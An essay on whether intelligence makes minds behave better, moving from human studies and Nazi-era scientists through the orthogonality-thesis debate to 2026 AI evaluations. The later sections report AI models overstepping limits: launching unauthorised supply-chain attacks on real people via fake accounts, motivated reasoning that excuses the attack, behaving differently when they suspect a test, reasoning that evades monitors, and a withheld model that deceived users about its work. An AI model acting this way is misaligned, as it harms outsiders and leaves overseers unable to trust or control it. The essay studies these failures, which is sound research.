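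Able students also have less need to cheat. Salgado and colleagues argue that students who expect to fail are more willing to risk breaking the rules than those who expect to pass. Fear of failure could therefore link intelligence to honest behaviour even among students who care equally about honesty.

Other traits seem to matter more than intelligence for cheating. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020), which also pooled earlier studies, found the largest reliable effects for impulsivity, moral values and a tendency to justify bad behaviour as understandable. Intelligence may reduce impulsive cheating, but clever people can also think of better excuses, as many Italian professors did for taking the Fascist oath.

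Experiments on lying offer slightly more evidence that reflection improves behaviour. Researchers encourage some people to answer on instinct, for instance by hurrying them, and then give them a chance to lie for money. Kobis et al. (2019) pooled the results and found that relying on intuition made people lie more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when the lie harmed nobody in particular. When there was a definite victim, intuition made no significant difference, perhaps because people also have an instinct not to hurt someone they can picture. Reflection therefore seems to reduce lying when the harm is abstract. But these experiments last only minutes and involve small lies, whereas Konrad Meyer had years to reflect on his settlement plans and went on drawing them up. The experiments also change how long people think rather than how well they can think.

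### Moral reasoning and ethics professors

Intelligence is more closely tied to reasoning about morality than to acting on it. In the best-known test, the Defining Issues Test, people read dilemmas and say which considerations matter most. Those who appeal to general principles instead of self-interest or obedience score higher. Scores usually correlate at between 0.2 and 0.5 with tests of intelligence and school achievement, partly because it is hard to do well without reading carefully. Such scores usually correlate more weakly with behaviour, at about 0.3 or less.

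Better reasoners do not all reach the same moral conclusions. Psychologists often ask people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. In three studies with 675 participants in total, intelligence had almost no correlation (−0.02) with a preference for saving the greater number. Supporters of bombing Japan often argued for saving the greater number, so greater intelligence on either side might not have settled their disagreement with Leo Szilard.

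Ethics professors provide a stricter test of whether moral knowledge improves conduct, because they think about right and wrong for a living and can be compared with colleagues who have similar jobs and education. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered eight issues, including voting, charity, organ donation, vegetarianism and keeping in touch with one's mother.

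The ethicists set somewhat stricter standards on some issues, but they did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of them. Eating meat is the most striking case. About 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that, across the eight issues, the ethicists' opinions predicted their behaviour unusually well for voting but unusually badly for charitable giving.

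Most of these answers were self-reports, which can be exaggerated, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some of them by sending the professors e-mails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62 per cent and professors outside philosophy 58 per cent, according to BioEdge, a difference too small to be meaningful. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of student e-mails actually answered about 64 per cent.

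Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes how Philipp Schönegger and a colleague repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, conclude that their findings challenge the view that explicit reasoning has much power to change how people act. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because people troubled by their own conduct may be drawn to ethics, and studying it could have raised their conduct to an ordinary level. The issues studied were also mostly minor, and an ethicist who is slow to answer e-mail might still refuse to denounce a colleague. Because all three groups were professors,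 the studies don't compare more and less intelligent people. They test whether moral expertise improves the conduct of people who are already able, and they find little sign that it does.

### Manipulation, prejudice and partisan reasoning

Two reviews found little or no link between intelligence and the "dark triad", psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others coldly). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* pooled 48 samples and found no support for the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to be more exploitative, or for the opposite hypothesis, that less able people manipulate others to compensate. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reached much the same conclusion from 143 studies, except for a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive and antisocial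 side of psychopathy.

These results are the best support from measured studies for the default claim. Intelligence seems to restrain rash behaviour slightly, but it has almost no relation to coldness or a willingness to use people. High intelligence and a cold character therefore occur together about as often as they would by chance. The combination may also be more dangerous than either trait alone. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which higher intelligence may go with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities.

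Research on prejudice gives Aaronson more support, and it is more relevant to his claim about Nazis than the crime records are. Across 67 studies with about 84,000 participants, people with lower cognitive ability held more right-wing views on average, with a correlation of −0.20, and studies of prejudice show a similar pattern. But most of these participants lived in modern democracies, where educated people often learn that prejudice is shameful, while German universities before 1933 taught many of their students the opposite.

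Ability may even help people defend what their own side believes. The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients did worse with the cream, since 75 per cent of users improved compared with 84 per cent of the others, but it can look effective because more users improved in total. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. When the same figures were presented as data on gun bans and crime, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, numerate people were more divided along political lines than everyone else.

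Other researchers have had trouble repeating this last result. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. It is safer to conclude that numerical skill does not remove partisan bias than that it makes the bias worse. Even this weaker conclusion is consistent with the conduct of the eminent scientists who signed the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three.

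### What a correlation of 0.2 would mean for elite scientists

Several of these results are close to 0.2. At that correlation, more than a quarter of people three standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly the top one in 740, would still be below average in conduct. Their expected conduct would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Intelligence would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in conduct, so individuals in this group would vary almost as much as people in general do, with a standard deviation of √0.96, or 0.98. The general average would therefore be 0.6 ÷ 0.98 = 0.61 of these smaller standard deviations below the group's own mean. In a bell curve, about 27 per cent of people fall below that point.

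The last column of the table gives the share of this group whose conduct would be as bad as that of the worst 2.3 per cent of the population.

| Correlation | Expected conduct | Share below average | Share among the very worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 38% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 17% | 0.1% |

If intelligence and moral behaviour had a correlation of 0.2, many brilliant people would still behave worse than average, but truly terrible conduct would be nearly six times rarer among them. Aaronson could fairly call that a real effect, though about 4,000 in every million brilliant people would still behave that badly.

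The calculation assumes that conduct is a single trait, that both conduct and intelligence follow a bell curve, and that the relation between them is the same at every level of intelligence. The first assumption is doubtful, since a man can be honest with money and indifferent to prisoners. The Finnish results cast some doubt on the third. If the benefit of intelligence levels off somewhere above average, a great physicist may behave no better than a competent engineer.

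Elite scientists are also selected for ambition, which may worsen conduct even if intelligence improves it. Success may also be a poor guide to differences in intelligence among them. A Swedish study of earnings, described by Hedrih (2023) in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, found that cognitive ability generally rose with income but stopped rising among the highest earners. Science probably rewards ability more directly than the labour market does, but a Nobel laureate and an ordinary professor may still differ less in intelligence than in reputation.

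Even if every assumption held, the historical record could hardly reveal the effect. Suppose that ordinary professors stood two standard deviations above the general average in intelligence and first-rank scientists stood three. With a correlation of 0.2, the first-rank group would average only 0.2 standard deviations higher in moral behaviour. If half of the ordinary professors joined the Nazi Party, and joining depended only on this trait, about 42 per cent of the first-rank scientists would have joined. The rate among the 16 laureates was 38 per cent, which is consistent with both this prediction and no effect. A historian would need about 600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 42 per cent, and Germany never had 600 first-rank scientists.

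## What does the human record imply for the orthogonality thesis?

The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller was a committed Nazi from his student days. His case alone shows that a highly intelligent person can support a terrible cause.

Teichmüller's case does not settle the whole possibility claim, however. He stood near the top of the human range, and someone who believes that minds become good only far above that range can reply that he wasn't clever enough. His devotion to a nation and hostility to outsiders were also common human motives, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers more or less any goal, including ones no human has had, such as making paperclips and nothing else.

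### Why the possibility claim doesn't need history

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky treats the thesis as a statement about every mind that anyone could in principle design. He asks readers to imagine aliens who offer a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, because which plan yields the most paperclips is a question of fact. He argues that if a mind can answer that question for pay, there could also be a mind that answers it and acts on the answer because it wants paperclips.

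In its weak form, Yudkowsky's thesis is only that such an agent exists among possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent needs no defect in its thinking, so pursuing the goal is only as hard for it as the goal itself is. Yudkowsky says the thesis does not predict what AI researchers will want to build. Aaronson's remark that it normally takes effort to separate intelligence from goals is therefore compatible with both forms, since the usual training methods can rarely produce a design even if it is simple.

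After listing scientists, Armstrong turns to what critics of the thesis would have to believe if they think there is some goal no highly intelligent agent could have. They would have to accept that a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. A being of unlimited intelligence that had the goal would also have to fail if it tried to design a more limited agent to pursue it. Nor could any training or evolutionary pressure produce such an agent by accident.

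He adds an argument about superintelligent machines that relies on oracles, systems that only answer questions about the world. A machine of ordinary human ability, with any goal, could ask a superintelligent oracle which action would best serve that goal and then take that action. Together they would act as one superintelligence with that goal. A critic could reply that a truly wise oracle would mislead a wicked questioner, but the critic would then have to hold that nobody could ever build an oracle that always answered truthfully.

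These commitments are hard to accept, so the possibility claim is very probably true. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do not prove this for machines that people could actually build. He says they are mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

One of Armstrong's constructions is a machine in which a simple part measures progress towards some goal and punishes failure, and a capable part works towards that goal in order to survive. A person with a gun to his head may likewise work hard for the gunman's goal without sharing it. Andrei Tupolev designed a bomber in a Soviet prison under similar coercion. Armstrong also says that some employees will organise the logistics of a genocide for their pay. A state can therefore pursue a monstrous goal with great skill even if many of its cleverest servants do not want that goal for its own sake.

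### The exchange under Aaronson's essay

The default claim is harder to settle by argument, because it is about the minds that will actually exist. In a comment on Aaronson's essay, Yudkowsky objected that all the evidence came from humans, who mostly share the same emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of the same culture. The direction in which intelligence shifts human motives may depend on the motives humans start with, so a mind that started with different ones might shift differently.

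Yudkowsky added that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on itself. He thinks reflection has several fixed points, which are sets of goals an agent would keep after thinking them over. He also thinks a mind that began with the goal of making paperclips would not end up friendly to people.

Aaronson answered that he had never denied that such minds are possible, and that if that was all the thesis meant, he accepted it fully. His own claim was only about the minds that people are likely or able to design. He expected future superintelligences to resemble GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". He thought the deeper disagreement was about method, since he was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AI just by thinking.

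Another commenter asked why someone so pessimistic should trust his own human analogies. Aaronson replied that the analogies only lowered his probability that AI would destroy the world, to the point where he did not know how to compare it with the probability that AI would save it. This position is much weaker than the essay's and easier to defend.

The historical cases give Yudkowsky's objection some support. Otto Krayer and Teichmüller were both gifted young academics in Germany in 1933. Krayer gave up a chair rather than profit from the expulsion of a Jewish colleague, while Teichmüller helped drive one out. If two people with so much in common could differ so widely, there is little reason to expect all possible minds to agree.

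Whether the weak human correlation carries over to AI depends on what produces it. Part of it probably comes from foresight, which helps abler players cooperate in repeated games. Any agent with goals could use such foresight, but it would not protect people who could not retaliate against a superintelligence. Schooling may also contribute, because able pupils absorb more of what their society teaches, including its morality. That could carry over to a machine that learns from human writing. Guilt and sympathy are less certain to carry over, because a machine might understand Krayer's letter to the ministry perfectly without being able to feel the distress he described.

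### Does learning about people make a mind care about them?

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more careful version of Aaronson's idea that knowledge and values go together in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He suggests a "root connection" between becoming sensitive to what matters for knowledge and to what matters ethically. A baby has to predict the people around it, so it learns to represent goals and beliefs that differ from its own. The child later uses the same skill to recognize whom an action harms and whether the harm was deliberate. By age three or four, children will resist an adult's rule that they consider harmful or unfair.

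Railton also cites brain scans showing that moral judgement relies heavily on general-purpose networks, which people also use for memory and for imagining the future. His students' reactions to the trolley problem also suggest that moral judgement draws on general abilities. Most would pull a lever to send a runaway trolley towards one worker instead of five, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Between 70 and 80 per cent said they would trust a roommate less for pushing the man, while the most common answer about the lever was that pulling it would make no difference to their trust. Railton thinks they were asking what kind of person would do such a thing, which partly involves predicting how that person would behave. If moral judgement depends this much on general intelligence, designers could not easily remove it from a machine without damaging the machine's other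 abilities.

He also cites psychopaths as support, since they tend to have poor impulse control and to misjudge likely bad outcomes, even for themselves. But the reviews of the "dark triad" linked low intelligence only to the impulsive side of psychopathy, so this evidence ties intelligence more to self-control than to concern for others.

Railton's claim about whole communities is stronger. He grants that a manipulative person can do well by exploiting a trusting community, but doubts that such people could build one that is good at gaining knowledge. He also expects cooperative societies to know more in the long run than societies that suppress dissent. Germany damaged its own science by expelling Jewish scholars, which fits this well. But a community can cooperate closely and still exclude outsiders. Railton himself notes that infants come to favour people they see as members of their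 own group, which he calls a "dark side" of social learning. Many signers of the 1914 manifesto endorsed a text they had not seen, apparently because they trusted their own side.

The main gap in Railton's argument is between understanding other people's goals and giving those goals weight. Prediction requires only the understanding. Railton says an artificial system could give weight to other people's goals without human feelings, which is true, but he does not show that learning to predict people would make it do so. He ends by suggesting that a superintelligence should see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". That gives it a reason to cooperate only while humans have something useful to offer, and he admits he can only speculate.

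### Would a superintelligence revise its goals?

The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. But they think a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which battles are worth fighting.

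Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary superhuman player of the board game Go. On the usual account, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a mind that far exceeds humans in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

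The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about all of these things, but that considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, and it rejects the idea because it is intelligent. It would also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, because that claim is false if "better" means "better for winning at Go".

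Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal. It can judge a new goal only by its present one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose the goal that led to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it already had. He allows for odd exceptions. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised to make many more if it did, the maximiser would change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

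He admits that this reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which his critics may deny. Humans often seem not to have one, though he suggests that this may come from confusion about what we want rather than from greater intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that a machine that can build vast structures around stars is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

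Müller and Cannon treat it as an empirical fact that people revise their goals after reflection. The physicists who changed course are weaker examples of this than they seem. Joseph Rotblat and Andrei Sakharov each responded to new facts, but seem to have kept their basic concerns and changed only how they acted on them, which a paperclip maximiser could also do. A scientist who had been indifferent to some group of people and came to care about them through argument alone would be much better evidence. Clear examples are hard to find among the weapons scientists, although a private change of heart may leave no record.

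### The case from moral realism

Dung's distinction between moral knowledge and moral motivation gives another answer to Railton and to Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win and has no reason to give up that wish, because without it he might join the other side.

This answer would fail if there were objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

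Each of its parts has substantial support among specialists. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. The figure was 41 per cent for internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily bring motivation or a reason to act. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are rational or psychologically normal, or in which other motives can override the moral one.

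Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have prevented the killing.

The history of scientists can't show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. First-rate physicists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb, and ethics professors behave much like other professors, so human ability is evidently not enough to make people agree on moral truths and act on them. But a moral realist can say that this requires far more intelligence than humans have.

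Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks it deserves a probability between zero and one. Suppose someone would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and gives the Tall Order a one-in-five chance of being true. If its truth would remove the danger completely, their estimate of the risk falls to 8 per cent. The reduction may be smaller, because a perfectly moral machine would not necessarily spare humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that if pleasure were the only good, such a machine might have strong moral reasons to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

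Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to a suggestion by Armstrong. Minds that revise their goals might settle at a limited number of end points, more than the single one that moral realism suggests but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. Designers would then need to give an AI starting goals that lead to a good end point.

### Replies based on language models

Some recent critics argue from language models rather than from all possible minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models because they learn human values from the same text as facts. It also argues that they need those values to find plausible answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to check against a goal. What the model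 has learned from people, including their values, leads it directly to the plausible ones. On this view, a machine that judged everything by a single goal would lose that guidance and have too many possibilities to search.

A machine cannot examine every possibility, but it does not follow that it must adopt human values to decide which ones to consider. Wernher von Braun did not examine every possible rocket design either. He learned from experience what was relevant, and this did not make him care about the prisoners who built the V-2. A machine could also learn which possibilities are worth considering without adopting the values of the people it learned from.

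The argument also assumes that authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable. That was true in Nazi Germany, where many readers accepted antisemitism. A model trained on a German university library of 1938 might have learned Nazi values along with chemistry. At best, the argument gives a reason to expect AI to share the values of its sources, whatever they are. Dung also points out that companies train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Systems trained this way often find ways to get the reward without doing what their designers intended.

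*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more modestly that, because language models understand morality well, nobody should simply assume that a superintelligence would misread its instructions as crudely as the machine in the paperclip story. That is reasonable, but it concerns moral knowledge, not motivation. The paper also warns that a machine with bad goals might have reasons to hide them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, also question the unspoken assumption that an AI system becomes more moral as it performs better.

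### Did the scientists know they were doing wrong?

In a summary of the paper for other philosophers, Dung follows Aaronson's history in saying that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. This is mistaken, since most of those who left had no real choice and few of those who stayed spoke out. Dung's distinction is still useful for asking what went wrong in the scientists who did harm.

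| What went wrong | Likely example | Would more intelligence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| He failed to see the wrong | A signer of the 1914 manifesto who did not check what the army had done in Belgium | Probably, if he had used it to look for the facts |
| He saw the wrong and acted anyway | Gerhard Rose, who objected to the typhus experiments and later arranged one | Probably not |
| He reasoned his way to approval | Fritz Haber, who argued that gas would save lives by shortening the war | Perhaps, but it might also have given him better arguments |

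Honest failures to see a wrong are hard to tell from excuses. Konrad Lorenz and Louis Fieser both pleaded ignorance later, but they had an obvious reason to do so. If honest failures were common, that would be encouraging for AI, because a more intelligent mind should notice more. But many of these wrongs were not hard to notice. Krayer saw at once that the dismissals were unjust, and his more eminent colleagues probably could too.

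Rose is the best evidence for Dung's view that someone can know what is right without being motivated to do it. Giuseppe Levi, who swore the Fascist oath against his own judgement, is a much milder case. But both men objected at first, so neither was an amoralist. They had some moral motivation, which something else outweighed.

Dutch doctors were already reluctant, so organisation could turn their reluctance into refusal. But if a machine had moral knowledge and no moral motivation, changing its circumstances could give it a selfish reason to behave well but could not bring out a conscience it lacked.

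Haber is harder to classify. His belief that gas would shorten the war was partly a factual error that better reasoning might have corrected. But he also enjoyed the power and the technical problem, so he had reasons to want the argument to succeed. If his reasoning mainly served what he already wanted, more intelligence would have made him more persuasive without making him more moral. This would be especially dangerous in a superintelligence, because it might also persuade the people who were supposed to restrain it.

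The scientists seem to have acted against their judgement, or found convenient reasons, more often than they honestly failed to see, which favours Dung over Railton. This conclusion is tentative because it relies heavily on what these men said about themselves, often years later.

### How far should the human evidence move a doubter?

Bayes' rule can show how much the human evidence should matter to someone who doubts that it applies to AI. To use the rule, a person multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

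Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable at the start: that intelligence makes humans slightly more likely to behave well, with a correlation of 0.2, and that it has no effect. On the assumptions used earlier, 42 per cent of the laureates who could join the Nazi Party would have done so under the first hypothesis, and 50 per cent under the second. Six of the 16 joined. That result is about 1.55 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so its probability rises from 50 to 61 per cent. The true rise should be smaller, because the laureates' ages explain much of the pattern.

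The measured studies are stronger evidence. Suppose all the human evidence together is four times as likely if the push is real as if it is not. Even odds would then become four to one, a probability of 80 per cent.

To extend the argument from humans to AI, suppose that advanced AI has a 40 per cent chance of bad goals if intelligence does not push it toward good ones, and a 20 per cent chance if it does. For simplicity, suppose also that AI gets no push if humans get none. If humans do get one, the doubter thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that AI does too, while a more optimistic person puts that chance at 80 per cent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

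| | Doubter | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a push in AI, before the human evidence | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of a push in AI, after the human evidence | 16% | 64% |
| Chance of bad goals, before | 38% | 32% |
| Chance of bad goals, after | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Chance of bad goals if the human push were certain | 36% | 24% |

The human evidence should lower the doubter's estimate of the chance of bad goals by 1.2 percentage points. Ignoring it would be a mistake, but even perfect proof that intelligence improves people would lower the estimate by only two points. Evidence that the push carries over to AI systems would matter far more. If it raised the doubter's probability of carry-over to the optimist's 80 per cent, the estimate would fall by another 9.6 points, eight times the drop from the human evidence. Such evidence has to come from AI systems, so further research on German professors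 could not provide it.

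## Do more capable AI models behave better?

Developers and governments now test AI models regularly, so human history is not the only evidence of how these models might behave. The tests do not show that more capable models behave better. In one large comparison from 2026, OpenAI's models misbehaved more with each step up in capability, while Anthropic's got worse and then improved sharply.

Capability here means how well a model performs difficult tasks, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. The tests mostly measure alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. Alignment differs from morality, since a perfectly aligned model might obey a wicked owner. But the most serious failures involved deceiving people or trying to harm them, which is bad by either standard.

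### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge. It let them use the live internet and switched off some safety filters to see everything they could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

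In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Nobody had told the model to attack this person. It did so because the project looked like a way to solve the challenge.

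In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were a character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the attack would be evidence of poor judgement about facts rather than bad goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue its task in a simulation that could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be within the rules and whether it would do harm.

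After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but a direct order evidently restrained the model far more than evidence that someone would get hurt.

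Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

This looks like the moral knowledge without moral motivation that Dung describes, but a model may instead fail to use its moral knowledge during a long task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. In that case the model's fault would be closer to thoughtlessness than to indifference,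 though the harm would be the same.

Mythos 5 also made what looked like excuses. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, the model took signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue, whereas honest errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, although they had no access to the training details. The model's reasoning resembles Fritz Haber's case for gas, even if nothing in the model corresponds to his love of power.

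Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. Anyone who made that inference about Mythos 5 would have been wrong. Talking to the model might not have corrected the mistake, because it usually gave sound answers about the attack once it had enough facts.

### Eight models compared

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target, a record of failed attempts, and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to complete such an attack, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

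| Model | Developer | Attempted the full attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
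| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Among the three OpenAI models, the rate rises with capability. It also rises from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. The pattern does not hold for Mythos 5.1, which attempted the full attack about 200 times less often than Mythos 5.

GPT-5.5 deserves little credit for making no attacks, since it mostly cited practical obstacles. A chemist who can't make nerve gas likewise deserves little credit for not making it. When the stronger OpenAI models held back, the reason they gave was mostly that an attack was harmful or against the rules. These models gave better reasons for restraint but attacked more often, perhaps partly because they were more able to.

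Other tests rank the same models differently. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more than the two earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI's own evaluations suggest that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to "jailbreak", or talk out of its safety rules. These findings are compatible because a model can resist a malicious user and still overstep its limits when a hard task gives it a reason to.

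A model's behavior also depends on the setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

Counting failures also leaves out how bad they are. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, notes that in an earlier comparison Claude Mythos behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6. It argues that a model's average conduct can improve while its remaining failures do more damage, because people give a stronger model more power. If failures became one-fifth as common but each did ten times as much harm, expected harm would double.

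### Better behaved, or more suspicious?

The sharp improvement in the later Claude models would be good evidence for Aaronson's side if we could be certain that they behave equally well when nobody is testing them. But those models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion explains the change. AISI's researchers think their data cannot settle the question.

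Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test of its alignment, and is otherwise as prone to attack as Mythos 5. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs to bring the attack rate down from 60 to 0.3 per cent. Unless suspicion was nearly universal, training must have caused part of the drop. But researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and it may have others.

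Suspecting that a scenario is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. This is only a partial defence, because the attacks were still outside its assigned task, and Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

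Researchers who test AI models are losing the secrecy that the British had at Farm Hall, and they may also be losing the ability to follow the models' reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, researchers will have the most difficulty judging the behavior of the most capable models.

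### A more capable model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

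This case counts against the idea that each gain in capability brings better conduct, though one model cannot show a trend. It also shows how selection could bias comparisons of released models. If companies hold back the capable models that behave badly, these comparisons will make capable models look better behaved than they are.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That policy makes sense only if capability can grow faster than alignment.

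### Changing conduct without changing capability

Researchers can also start from one model, train copies of it in different ways and compare the copies' behavior. Since the copies have about the same general ability, any large difference in their behavior must come mainly from the training.

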